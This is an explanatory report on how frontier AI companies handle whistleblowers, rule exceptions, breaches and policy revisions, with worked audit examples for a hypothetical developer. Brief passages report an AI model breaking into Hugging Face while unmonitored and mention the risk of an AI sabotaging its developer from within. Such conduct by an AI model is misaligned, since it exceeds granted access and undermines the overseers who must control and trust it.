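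Employees can report only what they can see. Since July 2026, Anthropic has promised to show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with ordinary clearance, who get a lightly redacted version. The company cites its growth and the sensitivity of some information. This is a reasonable precaution against leaks, but it means fewer people could notice a false statement in the redacted parts.

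### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident independently. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called this a "breach of trust" and insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but it did not disclose them.

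According to press reports, OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). OpenAI had some reason to worry about leaks, since the dismissals followed the arrest of one of its engineers, who was accused of bugging an executive meeting room.

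The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, defend what each of them did. The reasons that OpenAI gave Korbak and Wang come from their separate posts on social media, which Forlini reports:

- Korbak posted that OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. Talking to METR, he wrote, was his job. The letter adds that OpenAI was still writing its rules for such an investigation while he was working on it.
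- Balesni, according to the letter, was discussing with other companies how to keep AI models possible to monitor. He believed that senior people supported this work, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared.
- Wang posted that the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By the letter's account, she had permission to use the inbox for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove her access, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

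Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without exposing the same secrets or its staff's private messages, and any developer must be able to fire someone who leaks a model's design. The researchers have an obvious interest in how people see their conduct. It is also possible that they broke a written rule by doing what their colleagues had always done.

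The dismissals affect other employees regardless of who is right. Korbak and colleagues argue that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". They say former colleagues are now afraid to speak and to work in ways that were recently routine. This account is secondhand, and no survey has tested it. But an employee who knows only that three safety researchers lost their jobs over sensitive information, and not what they did, would be sensible to avoid outside evaluators and perhaps to avoid asking awkward questions.

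At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Such a promise would help less than it seems to, because OpenAI already maintains that it did not fire anyone for that. The researchers themselves made a more practical request for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Fennick could list the evaluators that staff may talk to, the subjects they may discuss and the channels they must use. It could also require the safety committee to review the evidence before the company dismisses anyone who has raised a concern or worked with an outside evaluator in the past year. If the evidence is good, the review delays the dismissal by a few days, during which Fennick can suspend the person's access to its secrets.

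### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has protected some AI employees since January 2026. A developer of frontier models may not punish these employees for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the Act. It also may not use a contract or policy to prevent such reports. Employees need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but they do not have to be right.

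Since the Act requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, a report that a company has ignored its framework can also be protected. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding anyone the report accuses. The monthly update usefully adds to what Anthropic has promised, because someone has to review the case again each time.

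The Act protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Fennick's biologists would qualify, but its API engineer, who noticed that a new filter let through too many dangerous requests, might have to argue that her job does too. A contractor doing the same work would have no protection under these rules.

SB 53 also protects employees only when they report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. METR, Redwood Research, journalists and people at rival companies are not on the list. So even if Korbak's account is accurate, the law would probably not protect his conversations with METR, although it might protect safety warnings he gave his managers.

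Finally, many real problems are too small to count as catastrophic risks under the Act or break only a company's internal rules. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If Fennick's limit of 5 in 1,000 appears only in an internal document, a report that a team exceeded it might not show a violation of any law.

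Other laws fill some of these gaps. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any job who report a suspected violation of law to the government or to a superior, but it does not cover reports of dangers that break no law. Federal securities law protects people who tell the Securities and Exchange Commission that a company has misled investors. That could matter more at Anthropic now that its shares trade publicly, because employees of listed companies are also protected when they report suspected fraud against shareholders to a manager. Federal trade secret law lets an employee reveal secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but not to an outside evaluator, to report a suspected violation of law.

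The European Union's Whistleblower Directive, which covers breaches of the EU's AI Act, protects a broader group of people, including contractors and job applicants. A company normally has to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Someone who goes to the press may be protected if official channels have failed or if the danger to the public is imminent. In each case, the report must still concern a breach of law.

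Anyone building an internal system should promise more than the law requires. In the contracts that people sign, Fennick can extend protection to every employee and contractor and name an outside evaluator as a permitted recipient.

### Is anyone answering?

A company should measure the time from the first sign of trouble in its logs to a decision. Detection times alone would have made OpenAI's response in September look excellent, because nearly all of the delay came after a person had begun to investigate. Averages can also hide long delays. If Fennick's reviewers answer 57 alerts in 10 minutes each and leave one for 30 hours, the average is about 41 minutes and the typical alert still takes 10. The monthly report should give the share of alerts that missed the deadline and describe the slowest one.

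Fennick should also track the share of alerts that somebody reviewed at each severity level. Reviewers under pressure can bring this figure to 100% by closing alerts without reading them. If the typical review falls from 10 minutes to 40 seconds, either the alerts have become much easier to assess or reviewers have stopped reading them.

Drills are the best way to find out whether escalation works. The head of audit could slip five invented incidents into the review queue each week and count how many the reviewers catch. Other drills should test the default rules for when a decision-maker can't be reached, for example by staging an emergency on a Saturday night when the duty manager is on a plane. To test the process for raising concerns, an auditor could send an invented complaint through the anonymous channel and check whether an acknowledgement arrives within two days. The company should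 tell staff that it runs these drills, or they will feel tricked when they find out.

A year in which nobody reports a concern is the hardest result to interpret. It might mean that nothing went wrong, or that people were afraid to report, did not know about the channel or raised concerns only informally. An anonymous survey can help to distinguish these explanations. Suppose 40 of Fennick's 1,000 employees say they saw something in the past year that they thought broke a safety rule. If each had even a 10% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of no reports at all would be about 1.5%, so the directors should conclude that the channel is broken. If only two employees had seen anything, the chance of no reports would be 81% at the same reporting rate, and the directors could infer almost nothing about whether the channel works.

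## Exceptions, breaches and changes to the rules

A vaccine maker that uses Fennick's API complains that the biology filter blocks a fifth of its ordinary questions. The API team wants to loosen the filter for this one customer. Fennick could refuse, change the rule for everyone, or grant an exception, which is a recorded permission to depart from a rule for a stated reason and period. The team could also loosen the filter without telling anyone, which would be a breach.

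Every company with strict rules gets requests for exceptions, and many are reasonable. A company that refuses them all will probably find that teams stop asking. But it is hard to allow some exceptions without teaching everyone that the rules are negotiable.

### An exception register

Fennick keeps a single list of every exception that anyone has requested. Whoever set a rule, or someone above them, decides whether to grant an exception to it, and the team that benefits never does. The chief executive and the chief risk officer set the biology limit, so both must sign an exception to it. Neither may allow more risk than the board has accepted. Three entries might look like this (all illustrative):

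| Request | Reason | Substitute safeguard | Decision | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A looser biology filter for the vaccine maker | The standard filter blocks a fifth of its work | Only 12 named users have access, and a biologist reads every flagged conversation within a day | Granted | After 90 days, or at once if anyone else uses the account |
| Research agents run without the automatic monitor | The monitor keeps crashing a long job | 10 agents run instead of 50, and an engineer watches them | Granted | After 5 days |
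| The assistant team skips a filter test before a release | The testers are on holiday | None | Refused | |

The substitute safeguard should address the same danger as the rule it replaces. Extra security training for the vaccine maker's staff, for example, would not help Fennick notice someone asking how to make a weapon. In 2024, Anthropic described a similar plan to adjust its safeguards for some trusted partners and treat the vetting of those partners as a "compensating control".

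The expiry date matters because exceptions often outlast the reasons for them. Fennick's servers already check the expiry date on each approval, so they can restore the standard filter automatically on day 91. The vaccine maker can apply again, but after two renewals Fennick should either change the rule or end the arrangement.

Someone also has to consider the exceptions together. Suppose the standard filter lets through 4 dangerous requests in 1,000, against a limit of 5, and the looser one lets through 50. If 2% of all dangerous requests came from the vaccine maker's account, Fennick's overall rate would be:

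(0.98 × 4) + (0.02 × 50) = 4.92 in 1,000

That is just inside the limit. A second exception on the same terms would raise the rate to 5.84, although each looks acceptable alone. If good vetting cut each customer's share of dangerous requests to 0.2%, Fennick could grant ten such exceptions with the same total risk as one.

The chief risk officer's monthly report should give the number of open exceptions, their combined effect, the oldest one, and how many were renewed or refused, broken down by team. If the officers have refused none of the last 60 requests, they may be approving them without much thought. If 30 of the 60 concern the same rule, the rule probably needs rewriting.

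Anthropic's current policy is looser about some departures. When a risk report describes a safeguard, Anthropic promises either to keep to that description or to track and report "noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in a later report. It should also try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. The clause does not require Anthropic to get permission beforehand, and the next report may be six months away.

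### After a breach

Suppose the API team had released the filter that let through 9 dangerous requests in 1,000, and it ran for 11 days before anyone noticed. The team should restore the old filter immediately and tell the chief risk officer the same day. The risk staff should then search the logs for dangerous answers, ask whether other teams have done the same thing, and find out how the release got past its gate. The board's safety committee should receive a written account of the cause and the name of the person who will fix it within a month. The breach should stay open until somebody outside the API team has checked that the fix works.

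By then the team lead may point out that nothing bad happened and ask the chief risk officer to sign an exception covering the 11 days. The chief risk officer should refuse, even if they would have approved the same request in advance.

One reason is that the good outcome proves very little. Fennick expects 28 serious attempts a year through the API, which is fewer than one over the 11 days, so even a terrible filter would probably have avoided an accident. People still find such luck persuasive. Diane Vaughan described how, before the Challenger disaster, engineers came to accept damage to the shuttle's rubber seals because flight after flight returned safely.

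A retroactive exception would also remove the reason to ask first, because a team that expects forgiveness loses nothing by releasing the filter and requesting permission only if someone notices. The board needs to know that a release bypassed the gate, but it would see the release counted as an exception instead of a breach. If the API team still wants the faster filter, it can apply for an exception that starts today.

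Fennick should be lenient with people who report their own mistakes quickly, since harsh punishment would encourage them to hide the next one. It should punish people much more harshly for concealing a breach than for causing one by accident.

Sometimes an investigation finds that no rule covered what happened. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had underestimated what the model that broke into Hugging Face could do, so it was not running its new monitoring on that model. OpenAI then made the monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. That is a sensible response, but the record should show that the rule came after the incident, so that later readers don't think somebody ignored it.

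### JPMorgan's 330 breaches

The best-documented case of a company monitoring its risk limits without enforcing them is JPMorgan's. In early 2012, the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its spare deposits, was building very large positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes what followed.

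One of the bank's main limits applied to value at risk, an estimate of the most the bank should lose on 95 days out of 100. In January, the office's trades pushed the whole bank over this limit for four days in a row. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer approved raising the limit from $125 million to $140 million until January 31. According to the request for the increase, a better model for measuring the risk should be ready by the end of the month.

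The new model took effect before the temporary increase expired. Overnight, it cut the office's measured value at risk from $132 million to $66 million, though the office had not halved its positions. The increase could then expire without forcing anyone to sell. Formally, the bank had handled the exception properly, with a senior approval and an expiry date, but before that date it had changed how it measured the risk.

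The model was also faulty. The bank's own task force reported in January 2013 that the model ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by copying and pasting. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably made prices look half as volatile as they were.

From January to April, the portfolio breached five of the bank's risk limits more than 330 times. Managers and risk staff received reports of the breaches, but none of the breaches led to a thorough review of the portfolio. When one measure projected that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, a senior risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage". The portfolio later lost at least $6.2 billion. In May, the bank abandoned the new model and raised its published estimate of the office's value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

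The office had begun work on the new model the year before because it believed the old one overstated its risk, so it does not seem to have invented the model just to escape the limit. That makes the case a more useful warning, because people who sincerely think a measure is too strict will work hardest to replace it when it gets in their way.

An AI developer could make the same mistake with a test. Suppose the API team argues that 200 of the 1,000 dangerous requests are unrealistic, and removes them. If 6 of the filter's 9 failures were among those 200, the new result is 3 in 800, or 3.75 in 1,000, and the filter passes. The team may be right about the 200 requests. But if a team is over a limit, Fennick should keep judging it by the old test until it is back under the limit. Fennick should also report the results of both tests for a few months after the change.

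### Anthropic's lapses in 2024

A year after publishing its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic reviewed its compliance and disclosed four shortcomings in October 2024. On the same day, it published version 2.0 of the policy, which changed most of the rules involved.

| What happened | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities finished three days after the three-month deadline | It extended the interval to six months and clarified how to count it |
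| Staff replaced the placeholder tasks for testing autonomy without updating the policy that named them | It stopped specifying tests in advance and asked for a case that the model is far enough from each threshold |
| Some tests left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities | It began tracking such gaps systematically, and required testers to match the effort it expects from attackers |
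| Tests in one area were not designed to establish the required safety buffer | It dropped the number and asked for informal estimates of how further scaling would affect results |

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The three-day delay looks trivial, and Anthropic used the time to improve the tests. Omitting the techniques was potentially more serious, because it can make a model look weaker than it is. One of them, best-of-N, lets the model try a task several times and counts its best attempt. A determined attacker would surely try more than once, and a model that succeeds at a task 20% of the time has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

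The safety buffer was meant to provide a warning before a model became dangerous. Anthropic's tests were supposed to leave a sixfold margin for scaling (growth in computing power and in how efficiently training uses it). Anthropic dropped this figure after concluding that nobody could yet predict such a margin with confidence. That was reasonable, but Anthropic also noted that quantitative predictions might become necessary later, when abilities may improve less smoothly.

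Anthropic said it had learned that its policy needed more flexibility and that it needed to track compliance better. The lapses directly support better tracking. They don't by themselves support more flexibility, since a team that misses a deadline by three days needs a three-day exception, not an extra three months. Anthropic did have a separate reason for flexibility, having found that the three-month interval forced teams to test often when they could have been improving the tests.

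### A narrower security standard

The next disputed change took effect on May 14, 2025, when version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy narrowed the security requirements of ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels. The requirements, meant to stop people from stealing a model, had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee working for a foreign intelligence agency. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

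Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened one of its own requirements at the last minute in order to meet it. Anthropic disclosed the change in a footnote and a changelog, but few people would have noticed it there.

Anthropic gave two reasons in the changelog. First, it thought the danger from weapons at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It considered a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards on almost any question, more likely to cause this than theft, so the few employees who could steal the model did not change the risk much. Second, for models that could automate AI research, its main worry was that an AI system would sabotage the company from within, which does not require theft.

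These arguments have merit, but the first is incomplete, because an insider who stole the model could post it online, where many people could use it without safeguards. Theft may be the less likely route but still likely enough to matter. Anthropic did not state in the changelog whether its security would have met the old wording, which readers would most want to know.

### The dispute over version 3.0

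Version 3.0, published in February 2026, was a complete rewrite. It dropped Anthropic's earlier description of the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". It also moved some of the most demanding requirements, including security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model, from Anthropic's own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry.

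Anthropic explained that the old design had met three obstacles:

- The thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Even a long laboratory trial gave an ambiguous answer, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
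- Governments had acted slowly, and had shifted their attention to competitiveness and growth.
- A single company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called its strictest security standard "currently not possible".

Anthropic also argued that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. It could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels so they were easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

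Critics argue that a rule does not restrict a company that loosens it whenever following it would require a sacrifice. Events in the months before version 3.0 give this argument some support. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. On February 10, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a higher one. This weakened the policy less in practice than it might seem, because Anthropic had already promised reports on the risk of sabotage for all its more capable models, and the new policy required regular risk reports.

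Williams and Freund, who study AI governance, also viewed the change negatively at first. They thought that the promise to pause had made deploying a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and that a report admitting to unacceptable risk while justifying the release would not provoke the same reaction. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But they noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place, and they ultimately preferred an honest statement of what the company would do to a promise to pause that they had doubted it would keep.

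Both sides can appeal to the policy's original purpose. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite of the policy, lists "forcing functions" first among the original goals. These are rules that make a company work urgently on safeguards because it cannot proceed without them. Anthropic says this worked, since the need to meet ASL-3 pushed it to develop better filters against weapons questions. That is evidence for keeping rules strict, at least where a company can meet them with effort.

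A company has a reason to deny that a rule applies if following it would do the company serious harm. If declaring that a model has met a threshold would force a ruinous pause, executives will look very hard for reasons to think the model falls short. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for accelerating AI research fits this argument, because meeting the threshold did not require the company to stop. Critics can point to the same fact as a sign that the threshold restricts very little.

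### When a competitor goes first

Many of these arguments are about what a company may do when a rival is less careful. Anthropic's first policy had a narrow exemption for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version's exemption was much broader. Williams and Freund recount that it allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. Under version 3.0, Anthropic instead starts with more modest commitments and adds to them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

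Under version 3.4, for example, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong argument for its model's safety, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying its own work until it can. It will also make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better and no more costly to adopt, but it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. These promises may encourage companies to improve together, but the first depends on evidence about rivals that Anthropic will often lack.

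OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as updated in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first "rigorously confirm" that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute.

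On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first model to reach Critical for hacking. OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the time but still applying the existing version, most of which dated from 2023. Anyone relying on the clause should check whether the rewrite has kept it.

The public announcement is the best of OpenAI's conditions, because it lets outsiders challenge the decision. The condition that a company remain more protective than its competitor is easy to meet when the competitor is careless. If a competitor's filter let through 100 dangerous requests in 1,000, Fennick could raise its own limit from 5 to 90 and still comply. The check on overall risk is stricter, but Fennick's looser filter would seem to add little danger because attackers can already use the competitor's model, and a third developer could then make the same argument. If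 the competitor later repaired its filter, Fennick would have the weakest one. Fennick should therefore treat any such adjustment as an exception with an expiry date, and end it early if the competitor's filter improves.

### Telling a revision from an evasion

Rules for a new technology have to change, and people often discover that a rule is badly written only when they first have to apply it. A change made just before a rule would constrain the company can therefore be right, but it is still suspicious. Asking which decision would have come out differently under the old rule helps to distinguish a justified change from an attempt to avoid the rule.

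| Change | Timing | Reasons published then | Decision it affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan's new risk model, 2012 | While a temporary limit was about to expire | None | The office would have had to cut its positions or ask for another increase |
| Anthropic's longer testing interval, 2024 | After tests finished late | Yes | None still pending, though similar delays would now be within the rules |
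| Anthropic's narrower security standard, 2025 | Eight days before the first release under it | Yes, briefly | Possibly that release, if security fell short of the old wording |
| Anthropic's version 3.0, 2026 | Two weeks after a threshold became hard to rule out | Yes, at length | Whether a later model would require an affirmative case |

By these tests, JPMorgan's change looks by far the worst. The 2024 interval is fairly easy to defend. The 2025 change is harder to judge because its timing was poor and the most important fact is missing.

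It also matters who approves a change. At JPMorgan, the office that was over its limit developed the new model, and the bank's model reviewers approved it in a hurry. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board's approval is a real check, although the two officials who propose changes also approve models under the policy. But since every revision goes through the same process, having been approved does little to show whether a particular revision is good.

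These questions apply to small revisions too. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that its threshold for AI research would not be met if AI tools were speeding up the work but overall progress was steady or slowing. The clarification took effect a week before the assessment date for its next risk report. Its published reasoning was that the threshold was meant to catch self-reinforcing progress, whereas a steady trend might just continue. The argument is plausible, but the company would have been in a better position if it had settled the point a few months earlier.

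Fennick can avoid much of this suspicion with a rule about changing rules. Stricter rules take effect immediately, while looser ones apply only to models whose training starts after the board approves the change, so no team can loosen the rules for a model it is already training. If waiting would do real harm, the team can ask for an exception under the old rule, which at least expires and appears in the monthly report.

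Before the board votes on a looser rule, the risk staff should apply it to past decisions. Suppose they find that it would have turned three of the last 40 decisions from refusals into approvals and changed nothing else. The directors should read those three cases before they vote. If the refusals now look like mistakes, the old rule was probably too strict. If one of them stopped a model that later turned out to be dangerous, the directors have a good reason to keep the old rule.

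## Testing whether teams and products are held to the same rules

Fennick's risk staff can use the 40 past decisions on which they try out a looser rule to check whether they applied the old rule evenly. They might find that most of the refusals went to the API team, while the assistant team got approval for similar-looking launches. Each decision may have seemed reasonable to the person who made it, and nobody would see the pattern without comparing the decisions.

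### What makes two cases alike

A company applies its rules consistently if it treats two cases the same way whenever they match on everything that matters to the rule's purpose. For Fennick's biology limit, the things that matter are what the model can do, who can use it and how well the safeguards work. The name of the team and the seniority of the person asking don't make an attack more or less likely, so they should not affect the decision.

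A company can treat customers differently and still apply its rules consistently. Fennick gave the vaccine maker a looser filter because the customer really needed one and accepted extra precautions. The difference is justified if any other customer with the same need and precautions would get the same answer. Fennick would be applying the rule selectively if it turned down a smaller vaccine maker that met the same conditions because that account was worth less. A good way to tell a justified exception from a selective one is to write down the reason for it and then look for every other case that the reason covers.

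A company can also be consistent and still reckless, for example by letting every team skip the filter test. And nobody can test consistency if the rule is so loose that no decision could break it. Most of the twelve safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions like pausing development.

### Meta's protected users

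Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, spent years defending cross-check, a programme that treated some users differently. When a user on a special list posted something that seemed to break the rules, the post stayed up until people had reviewed it again, while similar posts by most other users came down immediately. According to Meta's *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021), the company built the system to avoid removing posts by mistake.

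Meta told the Oversight Board, a body it funds to review its content decisions, that it was making about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its rules. Even if 99% of these were correct, there would be a million mistakes every day. Wrongly deleting a journalist's report on a massacre probably does more harm than wrongly deleting a holiday photo, so it makes sense to take more care with some posts than with others.

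But the programme grew to cover millions of accounts and allowed billions of views of posts that Meta would otherwise have taken down, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights*. In a confidential 2019 review quoted in Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program*, the company's own staff called the favouritism "not publicly defensible" and wrote, "We are not actually doing what we say we do publicly."

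The Oversight Board reported in December 2022 that Meta took more than five days on average to decide about a listed user's post, partly because of a backlog. The post remained fully visible during that time, when it was likely to spread fastest. The reviewers could then apply Meta's full range of policies, including exceptions that depend on context. Ordinary users' posts were much less likely to reach reviewers who could do that, so listed users also had a better chance of a favourable ruling.

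The lists had clear criteria for adding business partners and government leaders, but how journalists and civil society groups could be added was less clear. The Oversight Board concluded that the programme seemed designed more to satisfy business concerns than to protect human rights.

Meta also gave the Oversight Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check produced more accurate decisions than its normal checks. This is the most damaging finding, because accuracy was the whole justification for cross-check. Meta could have had new reviewers judge 1,000 posts from listed users and 1,000 similar posts from other users, without seeing who wrote them, and counted how many of the original decisions in each group were wrong. Without a comparison like this, neither Meta nor its critics could know whether the extra review made decisions more accurate.

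The Oversight Board made 32 recommendations, and Meta responded to each. It agreed to separate business partners from people listed for public-interest reasons wherever possible. It refused to publish its detailed criteria, saying people would use them to manipulate the system. The Oversight Board also asked for more than one employee to be involved in adding each name. Meta replied that this would take staff away from urgent work, and instead offered yearly audits of the lists and regular quality checks.

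Meta's legal and partnerships teams decided who was eligible for three of the six categories on the lists. Meta said these teams had the specialised knowledge, which may well be true. But if Fennick let the staff who look after its API customers choose which customers got a looser filter, it should expect those staff to choose the biggest customers.

In late 2021, Meta added a second form of cross-check that selects posts by their content rather than by who posted them. This is much closer to treating like cases alike, since any user's post can qualify.

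### Finding every launch

Fennick can test its own consistency in five steps:

1. List every model and launch, including the ones that nobody reported.
2. Check every decision that a rule did not apply.
3. Read a random sample of each team's files.
4. Compare how often the teams get exceptions for launches of similar risk.
5. Have separate reviewers judge the same cases without knowing whose they are.

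The order matters because an unreported launch has no file to sample, and a launch wrongly declared exempt will never need an exception.

Fennick's release register lists 120 launches in the past year (all figures are illustrative). The assistant team made 45, the API team 40, and the research agents team, for which a launch means putting agents to a new use, made 35. Teams report their own launches, so whoever checks the register needs a second list from another source to find any that are missing. Fennick's servers won't load a model without a signed approval, but a team could get around this by renting computers from another company, in which case the finance department would have a record of the bill.

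Suppose the computing bills show 100 launches, and 96 of them are on the register. The other four all belong to the research agents team. The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many launches are on neither list. The register caught 96% of the launches on the bills, so if it caught the same share of all launches, the true total is:

120 ÷ 0.96 = 125

The two lists together contain 124 launches, which leaves about one that is on neither list. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. The method assumes that a launch missing from one list is no more likely to be missing from the other. A team that hid a project from the register would probably keep it off the bills too, so the real number of missing launches is more likely to be above one than below it.

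A growing company's inventory quickly goes out of date. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) point out in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that rapid growth can cause significant departures from established processes, especially when it creates new teams. Fennick should compare the teams on its payroll with those in the register. A team that formed in May and has never registered anything may not know the register exists.

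### Checking what was left out

The next decisions to check are those about scope, where somebody has decided that a rule doesn't apply. They deserve more suspicion than exceptions, because people who grant an exception at least acknowledge that the rule applies. In the disputes over OpenAI and Microsoft's joint safety board, people who wanted to release something could say that it needed no approval.

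How a company labels a release can affect when it publishes safety information. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which it normally describes a model's abilities and safety tests. Google told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported that Google published the card in April, weeks after the release. An AI governance expert called the card "meager".

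Also in April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers without a system card, which is OpenAI's version of the same document. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get one because it was not a frontier model.

A company may reasonably want to try a model on a few people before writing a report on it, and a long report on every minor model would waste time that safety staff could spend on a major one. A missing report also doesn't mean that nobody tested the model. But the company should apply each of these reasons to every similar case. By the end of March, anyone with a free Gemini account could use Google's experimental model, so the "experimental" label no longer distinguished it from an ordinary release.

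OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-4.5 in February, although in the card's first version it also described that model as not a frontier model. It may have had good reasons to document GPT-4.5 anyway, since this was its largest model at the time. If so, frontier status did not decide whether a model got a card.

*Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by the campaign group PauseAI, argues that the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the promises Google made at the Seoul summit. Whether or not that is right, both companies would have avoided much of the argument if their rules had depended on facts that an outsider can check. Fennick could require a safety document for any model that more than 100 people outside the company can use. Teams could still argue about the threshold, but they couldn't avoid the requirement by calling a model with millions of users an experiment.

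Scope decisions are usually few enough for a reviewer to read them all. Suppose Fennick recorded 18 last year. The research agents team made 14 of them, and gave "internal use only" as the reason for 11. The reviewer then looks for other internal uses and finds that the assistant team ran the full biology test before trying a new version of its app on 200 employees, although it could have given the same reason for not running it. The assistant team was right to run the test, because Fennick's biology limit applies to users inside the company as well as outside. The research agents team's 11 decisions were therefore wrong, and it still has to run those tests.

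### How many files to read

Fennick's three teams make about 2,000 changes a year to its models, prompts and filters, far too many to examine in full, so a reviewer can read a random sample of the files. For each one, the reviewer checks whether the team ran the right test before the change went live, whether it tested the same version that went live, and whether someone authorized to approve the change signed off on it.

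If 5% of all the files deviated from the rules, a file picked at random would have a 95% chance of being clean. The chance of picking 59 clean files in a row would be:

0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048, or 4.8%

If the reviewer reads 59 files and finds no deviations, Fennick can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all files deviate. With 58 files, its confidence would be just under 95%.

This result applies to the company as a whole and is much weaker evidence about any one team. Suppose the research agents team makes 340 of the 2,000 changes. A random sample of 59 will contain about 10 of its files. If 26% of the team's files deviated, there would still be a 5% chance that all 10 were clean. The team could have broken the rules in nearly 90 changes, and Fennick's board could still have been told that the company passed.

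| Files read, all clean | Highest rate of deviation still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 149 | 2% |
| 299 | 1% |

Each team therefore needs its own sample. Three samples of 59 make 177 files. At half an hour per file, one person could read them in about 90 hours, or a little over two weeks. That seems a small amount of work for a company that spends $200 million a year running its models.

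Sampling saves little time when a team has few files. To be 95% sure that no more than one of the API team's 40 launches deviated, a reviewer would have to read 31 of the files, and might as well read all 40. Reviewers should also read every file on the most dangerous launches in any team, because even a low rate of deviation could include the launch of a model that can design a pathogen.

If the reviewer finds one deviation in 59 files, the true rate could be as high as about 8%. The reviewer could allow for one deviation by reading 93 files instead, which gives the same assurance as finding none in 59. But the reviewer has to choose between the two plans before starting. If the reviewer starts with 59 and extends the sample only after finding a problem, the team under review gets two chances to pass, and the confidence falls below 95%.

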